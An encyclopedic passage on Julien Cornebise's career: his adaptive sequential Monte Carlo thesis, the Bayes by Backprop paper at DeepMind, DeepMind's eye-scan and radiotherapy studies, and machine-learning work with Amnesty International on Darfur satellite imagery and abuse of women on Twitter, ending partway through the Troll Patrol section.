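# Julien Cornebise: from Bayesian statistics to DeepMind, Element AI and UCL

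## Career in outline, and the early work on sequential Monte Carlo

Julien Cornebise is a French statistician and machine-learning researcher. He trained in Paris in computational statistics, the study of how to carry out statistical calculations that have no exact formula. In 2012 he became one of the first researchers at DeepMind, the London artificial-intelligence company that Google later bought. After leaving in 2016 he turned to human rights and humanitarian work, first with Amnesty International and then at Element AI, a Canadian company whose London office he ran. His posts, in order:

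- 2009: doctorate in mathematics, Université Pierre et Marie Curie (Paris 6) and Télécom ParisTech
- between 2009 and 2012: postdoctoral posts at SAMSI and Duke University in North Carolina, the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, and University College London (UCL)
- 2012 to 2016: researcher at DeepMind, where he also helped create and lead a health research team
- from 2016: volunteer for Amnesty International, later an adviser
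- 2018 to 2019: director of research and head of the London office, Element AI
- 2021 to 2023: co-founder and acting chief scientific officer of ShiftLab, a product laboratory that grew to 31 people
- current: honorary associate professor of computer science, UCL

The job dates come from Cornebise's own web page. It gives no dates for the postdocs, but they fell between the thesis and the move to DeepMind. The honorary title dates back at least to the Element AI years, when a short Council of Europe biography, *CORNEBISE Julien*, included it.

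### Basic concepts

Machine learning means getting a program's behaviour from data instead of from hand-written rules. The programmer fixes the general form of the program, leaves many numbers in it open, and lets an algorithm set those numbers so that the output fits a collection of examples. In a neural network the open numbers are the weights. Each unit of the network multiplies the outputs of earlier units by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Large networks stack many layers of such units. (The particle filters described below also have weights, but these are something else: they measure how much each random sample should count.)

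Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the data are observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown, and rescales the product to sum to one, giving the posterior. Bayes by Backprop, the 2015 algorithm from Cornebise's DeepMind years, gives each weight in a neural network a distribution instead of the single value that ordinary training gives it.

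The rescaling step is the hard part because it requires a sum or an integral over every possible value of the unknown, which nobody can compute exactly outside a few convenient models. Monte Carlo methods avoid this exact computation by working with random samples.

Another tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution p is from another, q. It is the average of the logarithm of p/q over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence from p to q is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, while from q to p it is about 0.37. The first number is larger because the divergence grows quickly when q gives little probability to an outcome that is likely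 under p, which is the case here for tails.

### Thesis, prize and postdocs

Cornebise holds a master's degree in computer engineering and another in mathematical statistics. The statistician Éric Moulines supervised his doctoral thesis, *Méthodes de Monte Carlo séquentielles adaptatives* ("Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo methods"). An adaptive algorithm tunes its own settings as it runs. Grafiati's online bibliography *Dissertations / Theses on the topic 'Adaptatives'* lists the thesis at Paris 6 in 2009, under the number 2009PA066152. Paris also had a seminar on adaptive Monte Carlo methods, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and was continued by the Séminaire BIG'MC, a monthly meeting at the Institut Henri Poincaré.

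The thesis won the 2010 Savage Award in Theory and Methods. The prize goes each year to two doctoral dissertations in Bayesian statistics and econometrics, one theoretical and one applied. According to the *Savage Award* page of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis (ISBA), the theoretical prize is for "important original contributions" to foundations, theory or general methodology. The award was presented in Miami in 2011 (ISBA, 2011). It is good evidence that specialists thought highly of the work, but it doesn't show whether practitioners adopted the methods.

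Berger (2009) describes the Statistical and Applied Mathematical Sciences Institute (SAMSI), one of Cornebise's postdoctoral hosts, as a national institute that joins statistics and applied mathematics to the sciences that need them. It suited Cornebise's subject, having run a programme on sequential Monte Carlo in 2008–09, which was advertised in the newsletter of the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS). The MaRDI portal's *Julien Cornebise* page, an incomplete index, lists two further papers. One continues the work of the thesis, adapting sequential Monte Carlo with a "mixture of experts", a blend of several simple distributions whose proportions vary from place to place. The other applies adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples by a random walk through the possible values, to an epidemic model of human papillomavirus.

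### How a particle filter works, and how it fails

Sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, estimates a hidden quantity that changes over time, such as the position of an aircraft or the volatility of a share price, from one noisy observation at each time step. Whenever an observation arrives, the filter updates the posterior distribution of the hidden state given everything observed so far.

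The filter represents this posterior by N guesses, called particles, each with a weight. One round has three steps.

1. Propose. Each particle moves to a new position, drawn at random from a proposal distribution.
2. Weight. The filter multiplies the probability of that move under the model by the probability of the new observation at the new position, then divides by the probability of the move under the proposal. (For continuous quantities these are probability densities.)
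3. Resample. The filter draws a fresh set of particles from the current one, with chances proportional to the weights. Heavy particles get copied, light ones disappear, and the weights return to equality.

The first two steps are importance sampling, which Cornebise used again years later in work with Amnesty International and Element AI on tweets. It estimates averages under a target distribution p when one can only draw from another distribution q. Each draw x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), which corrects for how often q produces it. Dividing by the sum of the weights means that p need only be known up to a constant, so there is no need to compute the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule.

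For any q that covers the target, the correction becomes exact as the number of samples N grows, but it may need a very large N. During his doctorate, Cornebise worked on this problem with Moulines and Jimmy Olsson of Lund University. Their paper *Adaptive methods for sequential importance sampling with application to state space models* (2008) gives a simple example in which the target is a normal distribution with mean m and the proposal is a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. The variance of the estimated mean then grows like exp(m²)/N.

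When both variances are one, the weight of a draw x is exp(mx − m²/2), and the average squared weight under the proposal is exp(m²). Nearly all draws land where the target has little mass and get tiny weights, while a rare draw far out gets an enormous one. The chi-square distance between target and proposal, defined as the variance of the weights under the proposal, is exp(m²) − 1, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only m²/2. The last column below gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of direct draws from the target that the weighted sample is worth, as a share of N.

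| Gap m, in standard deviations | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Chi-square distance | Effective share of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 54 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,102 | 0.012% |

At a gap of three standard deviations, ten thousand draws have an effective sample size of about one. Adding particles is a poor remedy because the number needed grows exponentially as the gap widens.

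This gap appears in a particle filter whenever an observation is surprising. The standard version, the bootstrap filter that Gordon, Salmond and Smith published in 1993, moves its particles according to the model alone and uses the new observation only to compute the weights. If the observation is far from where the model predicted, or is very precise, few particles end up in states consistent with it. In principle, the filter can avoid this by drawing each particle's next state from its distribution given both the particle's present position and the new observation, and by also using that observation to choose which particles to move. All the weights are then equal. Outside some special models, though, sampling this way is difficult and slow. Statisticians had devised many approximations that needed less computation, but Cornebise and colleagues point out that some choices that look sensible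 perform worse than the bootstrap filter.

### The 2008 paper

They instead picked a measure of how bad a proposal is and had the filter reduce it. They rejected the obvious measure, the variance of the final estimate, for two reasons. First, in a sequential method the variance at any step depends on all the steps before it, so minimising it would mean re-optimising the whole history each time. Second, a proposal that suits one estimate, such as the mean of the hidden state, may suit another badly. The chi-square distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence don't depend on a particular estimate and, more importantly, a filter can estimate both from weights it has already computed.

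For example, four particles might have normalised weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared coefficient of variation of the weights is the number of particles, N, times the sum of the squared weights, minus one. The squares sum to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, which gives 4 × 0.52 − 1 = 1.08. The effective sample size is N divided by one plus that number, or 4/2.08, so the four particles are worth about 1.9. With equal weights, the squared coefficient would be 0 and the effective size 4; with all the weight on one particle, they would be 3 and 1. The second estimate uses the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. It is the logarithm of N minus the entropy, here 1.39 − 0.94, or about 0.45.

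Practitioners had long resampled when the first of these numbers rose too high. The paper proved what both numbers measure in a particle filter. It works with the auxiliary particle filter, a 1999 design by Pitt and Shephard that multiplies each particle's weight by an adjustment factor before the particles move, to favour those likely to land near the next observation. The model and the observations together define a target distribution over pairs of old and new positions. The adjustment factors and the proposal define another, from which the filter draws. Under mild technical conditions, as the number of particles grows without limit, the squared coefficient of variation converges to the chi-square distance between the two distributions, and the entropy-based number converges to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first result, in the paper's words, "does not come as a surprise". The proofs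 gave the existing practice a theoretical basis and made it possible to use both numbers to tune the simulation itself, which nobody had yet done.

If the criterion is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best adjustment factor for a particle is the probability of the next observation given the particle's current position. This holds for any proposal, so one can choose the factors and the proposal separately. With the chi-square distance, the best factor depends on the proposal.

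To tune a proposal, the paper restricts it to a family with an adjustable parameter, such as a normal distribution with a variable spread, and presents two algorithms. One draws the underlying random numbers once, holds them fixed, and searches for the parameter value that gives the most even weights by either measure. The other adapts the cross-entropy method, a technique for simulating rare events. It draws a small batch of particles from the current proposal, weights them, refits the parameter to the weighted batch, and repeats. For many common families the refit has an exact formula, which reduces the computation needed.

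The numerical test used an ARCH model, from econometrics, in which the hidden state has mean zero and a variance of 1 + 0.99x², where x is the previous state, so large values tend to follow large values. Over the long run the state has a standard deviation of 10, and the observation noise has a variance of 10. From time step 110 onward the experimenters fixed every observation at 60, six standard deviations from the state's mean. This is hard for a bootstrap filter. For a particle at 10, the filter draws the next position from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 10, so it almost never lands near 60. Even after particles reach 60, the standard deviation of the next draw is about 60, while the observation locates the state to within about 3. Only about one proposal in forty lands that close.

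Each filter had 5,000 particles, and a run of the optimal filter with 500,000 supplied the reference values. The adaptive filters adjusted to the outlying observations in one time step, where the bootstrap filter needed several, and from then on their mean squared error was ten times lower. They did as well as the optimal filter. Changing only the adjustment factors, and leaving the proposal as it was, brought no improvement over the bootstrap filter. Adaptation costs time, so the paper also ran a bootstrap filter with 15,000 particles to match the runtime of the cross-entropy version. The adaptive filter still won, by a factor of 3.5. (The text bases the error estimates on 500 filter means and the figure caption on 1,000 runs, a discrepancy that hardly matters for effects of this size.)

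The comparison is fair in computational effort, but the task was easy for the adaptive filters. In this model, which the paper itself calls a toy example, the optimal proposal has an exact formula, and the experimenters centred the adaptive proposals exactly where the optimal one sits. The filters only had to find the spread, whose correct value relative to the optimum was known to be 1. The cross-entropy filter started at 10 and settled almost immediately. This confirms that the tuning works when the family of proposals includes the optimal one, but gives little idea of what happens with a fifty-dimensional hidden state or a posterior that has several separate peaks.

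### What the theorems leave open

The theorems hold in the limit of infinitely many particles and give no rate, so a user cannot learn from them whether 5,000 is enough. With N particles, the squared coefficient of variation never exceeds N − 1. In the normal example with a gap of three standard deviations, the true chi-square distance is 8,102, but with 100 particles the estimate cannot exceed 99 and may well be much lower. The diagnostic is least trustworthy when a user most needs it, because the weights can look reassuringly uniform if every particle sits in the same wrong region. Cornebise and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote.

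Adaptive filters are harder to analyse because the standard proofs assume a proposal fixed in advance. An adaptive filter chooses its proposal based on the particles, which creates dependence between quantities that the proofs treat as independent. The 2008 paper states a central limit theorem for its adaptive filter, which would give the size of the random error for large N, but it omits the complete proof "for brevity" and leaves the convergence of the tuning procedures to a companion paper.

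This was more than a formality, since adaptation had already caused problems in Markov chain Monte Carlo. Radu Craiu's annotated bibliography, in the same ISBA bulletin that announced Cornebise's prize, includes work showing that an adaptive algorithm can lack the good convergence properties of the fixed algorithm it settles to. It also lists examples in which the sampler fails to converge on its target even though the adjustments fade over time. Craiu also warns that automating an inefficient algorithm tends to magnify the inefficiency.

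Theory for adaptive particle filters began with the simplest kind of adaptation, deciding when to resample. Arnaud and Le Gland (2009), in *SMC with Adaptive Resampling*, observed that the usual rules, which trigger resampling when the effective number of particles or the entropy crosses a threshold, rested on heuristic arguments and had not been proved efficient. Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2012), in *On adaptive resampling strategies for sequential Monte Carlo methods*, then established central limit theorems for such filters and bounds showing that the probability of a large error falls exponentially as particles are added. These bounds, unlike the 2008 theorems, apply to a finite number of particles.

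Tuning the proposal, Cornebise's own problem, is harder because the choice affects where every particle goes next. One response was to alter the algorithm until a proof became possible. A talk listed in the programme of the Séminaire BIG'MC did this for adaptive multiple importance sampling, a related scheme that needed only a slight change. Beskos, Jasra and colleagues (2013) addressed the general question in *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, which develops a theory for a class of filters that use their past samples to tune later moves. This theory is again asymptotic, so someone with a new model and a fixed computing budget still has to find out by experiment how many particles the model needs.

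## DeepMind, 2012 to 2016: Bayesian neural networks and health research

Most of the information about Cornebise's role at DeepMind comes from him or from a later employer. In an edited podcast interview on the website of Response-ability, a conference where he was about to speak, he calls himself the company's sixth researcher. He says he spent two years on research (printed as "financial research", probably a transcription error for "fundamental research"), then two years creating a healthcare team and working with clinicians. In its press release announcing his appointment in London, Element AI wrote that he had led "several fundamental research directions used in early demos and fundraising", without naming them.

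Google bought DeepMind in 2014, halfway through his time there. In the interview he mentions leaving two years later but gives no reason.

His papers from these years are a more reliable record than the biographies. The best known applies the Bayesian ideas from his thesis to neural networks, which involve many more unknowns.

### Bayes by Backprop

A neural network with a single value for each weight gives a single answer for any input, often a confident one, even if the input looks nothing like the training data. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues proposed learning a probability distribution for each weight instead. Drawing one value from every distribution produces a complete network, and repeating the draw produces more networks. These networks agree where the data determine the answer but can differ elsewhere, so the spread of their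 answers measures the uncertainty.

The ideal distribution is the posterior over all the weights, which nobody can compute for a network of practical size. Bayes by Backprop approximates it with a distribution, q, that gives each weight an independent normal distribution, and chooses the means and variances that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the posterior. Cornebise's adaptive particle filters used the same divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the target distribution, which the weighted particles represented. Bayes by Backprop averages over q because q is the distribution it can sample.

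The quantity to minimise is

F = KL[q(w) ‖ P(w)] − E_q[log P(D | w)]

where w stands for the weights, P(w) for the prior, D for the training data and E_q for an average over draws from q. The first term, the complexity cost, grows as q moves away from the prior. The second, the data term, is large when networks drawn from q fit the data badly. The normalising constant in Bayes' rule has dropped out, since it is the same for every q.

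Gradient descent needs the slope of this cost with respect to the settings of q. That is awkward because the cost is an average over random draws, and the draws themselves depend on those settings. The algorithm separates the two by drawing a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and computing the weight from it:

w = μ + log(1 + exp(ρ))·ε

Here μ is the mean of the weight's distribution, and log(1 + exp(ρ)) is its standard deviation σ, which is positive for any ρ. For example, if μ = 0.5 and ρ = −2, the standard deviation is log(1 + 0.135), or about 0.127, and a draw of ε = 1 gives a weight of about 0.627. Once ε is fixed, w is a smooth function of μ and ρ, so the chain rule gives the slopes. One of the two tuning algorithms in Cornebise's 2008 paper also fixed the underlying random numbers before adjusting the parameters.

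For a single draw, the estimated cost is f = log q(w) − log P(w) − log P(D | w). The algorithm computes two slopes,

Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ

Δρ = ∂f/∂w · ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ

and subtracts a small multiple of each from μ and ρ. Both use ∂f/∂w, which comes from backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. This is where the method gets its name, and it is why the method needs little new machinery.

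The formulas are simpler when q is normal. Let g be the slope of −log P(w) − log P(D | w), the part of the cost that comes from the prior and the data. Then Δμ is g, and Δρ is (εg − 1/σ)/(1 + exp(−ρ)). Suppose g = 2 for the weight above and the step size is 0.01. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.48. Since 1/σ is about 7.9, Δρ is 0.119 × (2 − 7.9), or about −0.70, so ρ rises to −1.993 and the standard deviation increases from 0.127 to 0.128.

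The 1/σ term always acts to widen the distribution, and εg can counteract it. If the data require a weight to be close to some value, the slope is positive for a draw above the mean and negative for one below it. In both cases εg is positive, and the distribution narrows until the two terms balance. If the data hardly constrain the weight, only the prior limits the spread.

Much of this had precedents. Hinton and Van Camp in 1993 and Graves in 2011 had fitted approximate distributions to network weights, and others had used the sampling formula for random hidden units in generative models. Blundell and colleagues applied the formula to weights, which are far more numerous than hidden units, and their gradient estimates are correct on average, unlike Graves's. Their version also works with any prior whose density is easy to evaluate, because it estimates the complexity cost from samples instead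 of requiring an exact formula.

They used this freedom to choose a prior that mixes two normal distributions centred on zero. In the settings they tried, the wide one had a standard deviation between about 0.14 and 1, and the narrow one between about 0.0003 and 0.0025. The narrow one favours weights very close to zero, while the wide one allows large weights. They held the prior fixed during training. Letting the algorithm adjust it gave worse results, because a prior has few parameters and quickly adapts to the network's poor initial weights, making it harder for training to move away from them.

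### What the experiments found

The main test was MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Blundell and colleagues trained on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose settings, and measured errors on a separate 10,000. The networks had two hidden layers and used none of the image-specific techniques that improve results on this task. The researchers mainly compared their method with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The table gives the test error for three network sizes.

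| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, single normal prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, two-part prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With the two-part prior, Bayes by Backprop matched dropout in accuracy. At 1,200 units the two differed by four images out of 10,000, far too few to show that either method is better, and at 800 units dropout was ahead by one image. Each training step took about twice as long as with dropout. On this task, the case for Bayes by Backprop therefore depends on what its distributions can do besides improve accuracy.

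One use is pruning. The ratio |μ|/σ measures how clearly a weight differs from zero, and is about 3.9 for the example weight above. Blundell and colleagues took a trained network with 2.4 million weights and set those with the lowest ratios to zero. Removing 75% of the weights left the error unchanged at 1.24%. Removing 95% raised it to 1.29%, and removing 98%, which left 48,000 weights, raised it to 1.39%. (The starting error is lower than the table's 1.32% because this network came from the end of training, while the table's network was chosen using the validation images.) Graves had pruned at most 11% of the weights, in a network about one-twentieth the size.

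The second experiment fitted a curve to noisy points generated from a straight line plus two sine waves. Outside the range of the data, where the curve could continue in many ways, an ordinary network predicted one continuation with almost no uncertainty. The range of predictions from Bayes by Backprop widened there, as it should. The paper shows this in two plots but gives no score for whether the ranges had the right width.

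The third experiment tested whether an agent could use the uncertainty to decide what to try. At each step the agent sees a mushroom's features and either eats the mushroom or leaves it. Leaving it gives a reward of 0, and eating an edible one gives 5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 or 5 with equal probability, an average of −15. The agent should therefore eat whenever the chance of poison is below one in four. But it learns about a mushroom only by eating it, so an agent that is cautious from the start may never find out which ones are safe.

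Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles this by drawing a model from the posterior and acting as if it were true. The draws vary more when there is little evidence, so the agent experiments at first and does so less as evidence accumulates. The Bayes by Backprop agent drew its networks from q, averaging two draws for each decision. The agents it was compared with used ordinary networks and acted at random 0%, 1% or 5% of the time. The agent with no random actions ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps, and the 5% agent appeared to explore too much. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both options from the beginning and soon made almost no mistakes.

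This is a good demonstration of the idea on an easy problem. The results average only five runs, and all the competitors kept a fixed rate of random action. A stronger comparison would have included an agent that explores less as it learns, or another Bayesian method.

### Limits and later standing

Treating the weights as independent limits computation, since the algorithm learns only two numbers per weight, but it discards any relationship between weights. Suppose the data constrain the sum of two weights fairly well but barely constrain either one alone. If each has a true standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99, the best independent approximation in this direction of the divergence gives each a standard deviation of only 0.14, because it has to shrink to stay inside a long, narrow region. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are known to underestimate uncertainty,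 which could make an agent stop exploring too early, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

The results also depend on the settings. With a single normal prior, the largest network made 204 errors on the test images, compared with 188 after ordinary training and 132 with the two-part prior. The method therefore needs a well-chosen prior, and choosing one takes work because the options listed for the learning rate, the number of samples and the three prior settings allow 324 combinations. The digit and mushroom problems are also small, so success on them is weak evidence of how the method would perform on networks many times larger.

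The algorithm is nevertheless still taught. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes for a University of Groningen course, gives it its own section in the methods chapter, which also covers dropout and ensembles (groups of separately trained networks). He also observes that most machine-learning models in practical use cannot indicate when an answer is uncertain, so the algorithm's inclusion in a course is weak evidence that it is widely used. Even DeepMind's eye-scan system, the main result of the health work that Cornebise helped to start, measured uncertainty with an ensemble.

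### The eye-scan study

Cornebise is the last author on two of the health team's research protocols from 2016, one on eye scans and one on radiotherapy. In medical research, the last position often goes to a senior member of the team. Each protocol sets out its study's data and methods in advance, so neither contains results.

The eye study was a collaboration with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its protocol first appeared in July 2016, and the revised version is *Automated analysis of retinal imaging using machine learning techniques for computer vision* (De Fauw, Keane and colleagues, 2017). The study covered about a million past examinations, which were either photographs of the back of the eye or optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. OCT builds a three-dimensional image of the retina from reflected light, much as ultrasound does from sound. The first version of the protocol included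 patients seen up to 29 February 2016, as Ophthalmology Times reported. The revision extended this to 31 January 2017, so data collection continued after Cornebise had left.

Hospital staff were to remove identifying details before any transfer and exclude patients who had asked the hospital not to share their data. The researchers did not seek individual consent, on the grounds that the records were historical and DeepMind would receive no identifiable information. While checking the procedure, they noticed that the hospital's anonymisation tool could leave identifying information in a small number of datasets, so DeepMind and the hospital's IT team wrote a second script to delete it. The agreement was to last five years, after which DeepMind had to destroy the data but could keep the algorithms.

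The results came out in *Nature Medicine* two years after Cornebise left. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam et al., 2018) lists him as an equal contributor with Pearse Keane of Moorfields and Olaf Ronneberger of DeepMind, and notes that he did the work while employed at DeepMind. He helped start the collaboration, create the dataset and define its clinical labels, and contributed to the software and project management. Other people designed the networks, analysed the data and wrote the paper.

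The system uses two neural networks in sequence. The first turns the raw OCT scan into a map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pocket of fluid or an image defect. Specialists had drawn such maps by hand for 877 training scans, marking only about three of the 128 slices in each to save time. The second network uses the map to recommend one of four levels of referral, from urgent to observation only. Its training set was 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, a small part of the million examinations in the protocol. The system combines the outputs of five copies of each network, and differences between the maps from the first network's copies show where a scan is ambiguous.

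The test used 997 other patients, whose later medical records supplied the correct answer. The system got 55 wrong, an error rate of 5.5%. Eight Moorfields experts judged the same scans. The best two, both retina specialists, had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six did significantly worse. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes, as they would in a clinic, five of them performed about as well as the system, which still had only the scan. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

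A single network trained to go straight from scan to referral had the same 5.5% error rate, so using two stages did not improve accuracy. With two stages, however, a doctor can inspect the map, and only the first stage needs retraining for a new type of scanner. The original system had a 46.6% error rate on scans from another manufacturer's device. After the team retrained the first network with 152 additional hand-marked scans from that device, the system made four errors in 116 patients, or 3.4%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%.

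The failure on the new scanner shows how badly an expert-level system can do after a change of equipment. All the patients in both tests came from one hospital group, although its 32 sites cover a varied population. The researchers also excluded scans of very poor quality and those without a clear diagnosis. The study compared recommendations on past cases and did not measure whether patients fared better. De Fauw and colleagues name a randomised trial as the next step.

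### The radiotherapy study

The other protocol concerned head and neck cancers. Before radiotherapy, a specialist marks the tumour and the healthy organs near it on a scan, so that the beams can avoid the organs. This can take four hours or more per patient. *Applying machine learning to automated segmentation of head and neck tumour volumes* (Chu, De Fauw and colleagues, 2016) proposed automating this work for both tumours and organs, on CT and MRI scans. The Health Research Authority's record, *Segmentation of head and neck radiotherapy scans with machine learning*, lists a study duration of five years and Google Health UK as the sponsor.

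Cornebise is not an author of the results, but in their 2018 preprint, *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy*, the researchers thanked him for discussions. The journal version, *Clinically Applicable Segmentation of Head and Neck Anatomy for Radiotherapy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2021), covers a narrower task than the protocol: 21 healthy organs, on CT scans only, with no tumours. The training data were 663 scans of 389 patients at University College London Hospitals.

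Nikolov and colleagues also had to decide how to score an outline. The usual measure compares the volumes inside two outlines, and it can give a high score despite errors that matter. If an organ is a sphere with a radius of 20 mm and the computer's outline is 1 mm too large all round, the score is still 0.93 out of 1, but a doctor who needs greater precision would have to redraw the whole outline. The team instead measured the share of the two surfaces that lies within a set distance of each other. They set this distance separately for each organ, based on the differences between outlines drawn by three experienced oncologists.

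On 21 test scans from the London hospital, the system showed no clinically meaningful difference from experienced radiographers for any organ. On 24 scans from the United States, it stayed within the range of human variation for 19 of the 21 organs. The exceptions were the brainstem and the right lens, possibly because some of the images were poor.

The American scans make this a better test of transfer to other hospitals than the eye study, but both test sets are small. Nikolov and colleagues had no data on ethnicity, so they could not check whether the system works equally well for different groups. The measurement that would matter most to a hospital is how much time doctors save after correcting the computer's outlines, and the team left that for later work.

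## Amnesty International and Element AI, 2016 to 2019: field data and the London office

After leaving DeepMind in 2016, Cornebise volunteered for Amnesty International on a project about Darfur, a region of western Sudan where the government and opposition groups had been fighting since 2003. Amnesty had reported in September 2016 on attacks by government forces in the Jebel Marra area, some with suspected chemical weapons. The government kept journalists and investigators out, so Amnesty relied on testimony and satellite images. Its few image analysts could study only small areas, and most of Darfur's villages don't appear on any map.

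### Decode Darfur

In October 2016 Amnesty asked its supporters to search the images. The launch announcement, Amnesty International's *Digital volunteers to expose Darfur human rights violations in 'revolutionary' crowdsourcing project* (2016), describes two phases, in which volunteers would first locate villages and then compare older and newer images to find which villages had been destroyed.

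In *Witnessing atrocities* (2018), Cornebise, Worrall and colleagues report that 28,600 people from 147 countries contributed 13 million labels in little more than three weeks. The labels covered 2.6 million image tiles, each about 100 metres square, so a typical tile had four or five. Together, tiles of that size cover about 26,000 square kilometres, far less than the mapped area of over 300,000 that Amnesty later gave. The paper credits much of the success to a forum where volunteers could ask about any image with one click. An Amnesty expert answered the early questions, and experienced volunteers later took over.

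To check the volunteers' labels, an expert analyst marked 4,187 tiles independently. The researchers then estimated how many volunteers each tile needs using the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew a set number of each tile's labels at random, compared the majority vote with the expert's answer, and repeated this 10,000 times. Precision, the share of tiles marked as inhabited that really were, rose with the number of volunteers and soon levelled off. Recall, the share of inhabited tiles that the volunteers found, hardly changed. Extra votes cancel out careless clicks, but they don't help when most people overlook a kind of dwelling, so the researchers suggest a more thorough tutorial for that problem.

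Cornebise and Daniel Worrall, then a doctoral student at UCL, used the labels to train a neural network. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and trained it further on 132,000 labelled tiles, half of them inhabited and half empty. This approach, called transfer learning, requires far fewer examples than training from scratch. They also flipped and rotated the tiles for variety. Rotation could push a hut near the edge out of the picture, so they added a border first, which reduced the test error from about 6% to about 4%. Further tests showed that 25,000 labels would have been enough.

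Detecting destruction needed more skilled labelling. Three experts marked destroyed villages and nearby tiles on similar terrain without destruction, producing 8,841 tiles for training, 1,104 for validation and 1,108 for testing. Cornebise and Worrall adapted the first network to predict both whether each tile showed habitation and whether it showed destruction. With both classes weighted equally, accuracy was in the low to mid 90s.

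Cornebise and colleagues ran the habitation detector over half a million square kilometres and then, without retraining, on an area 1,600 km further south, where Uganda, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. It marked so much of Uganda as inhabited that they at first suspected a failure, but the images showed small clusters of huts all along the roads. This is encouraging, but they judged the results only by eye, and they say that measuring performance there would require more expert labels. They published neither data nor code, because either could reveal the locations of vulnerable villages. Other researchers therefore cannot check the results.

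Accounts date the project differently because the work had two parts. The slides for Cornebise's July 2019 talk, *"AI for Good" in R and Python Ecosystems*, date it to 2017. Julia Ziemer, who interviewed him for a London School of Economics blog in 2020, connects it with a 2016 campaign. The volunteer campaign began in October 2016. Machine learning was not part of the original plan and was added after a chance meeting between the paper's authors, so 2017 is the better date for Cornebise's contribution.

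### The second Darfur detector

Cornebise then moved to Element AI, where a team built another destruction detector using commercial satellite images. Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020) describes the result. The team worried that a network trained only to detect destruction might learn to detect villages instead, since empty desert contains no destroyed buildings. So they trained it to estimate separate probabilities for intact buildings, destroyed buildings and no buildings. On the test tiles, precision for destruction was 85% and recall was 81%. The network correctly classified 88% of the tiles without destruction.

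The article concludes that if Amnesty used the system across Darfur, only 15% of its alerts would be false. This doesn't follow, because precision depends on how common destruction is, and the three figures imply that nearly half of the test tiles showed it. If only 1% of tiles across Darfur did, 10,000 tiles would produce 81 correct alerts and about 1,190 false ones, so 94% of the alerts would be false. The system could still be useful, since an analyst would check about 1,270 tiles instead of 10,000, but it would miss 19 of the 100 tiles that showed destruction.

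The price of images was a bigger obstacle. One set of high-resolution images covering all of Darfur would cost several million dollars, and free images were too coarse for the detector. Element AI tried to sharpen the free images with super-resolution but ran short of time and staff. Amnesty International concluded that organisations like itself could not yet make such tools part of their research. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025), a later paper on a related problem, cites the Darfur paper.

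### Troll Patrol: choosing and labelling the tweets

Element AI also worked with Amnesty, free of charge, on Troll Patrol, a 2018 study of abuse against women on Twitter. At an earlier weekend hackathon, Amnesty had tried to find abuse by searching tweets for offensive words. Milena Marin of Amnesty says in ChangeMakers' *The People v Twitter Trolls* (2019) that this produced many false positives, because people also use such words in positive ways.

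The new study covered 778 women: 324 politicians and 454 journalists. Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*, explain how they selected them. They included most women in the British Parliament and the US Congress, and journalists from seven news organisations, among them the New York Times, the Guardian, the Daily Mail and Breitbart. They left out anyone with a private or inactive account or more than a million followers. (The paper's detailed list adds up to 909 women, perhaps because it includes some whom the team later excluded.)

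About 14.5 million tweets mentioned at least one of these women in 2017. The team obtained a random selection of up to 10,000 a day, 2.2 million in all, and from these drew 215,000 in proportion to each day's real traffic. Volunteers would have spent most of their time on harmless tweets that revealed little about abuse, so the team added 60,000 tweets that a simple classifier from Amnesty's earlier work had flagged as likely abuse.

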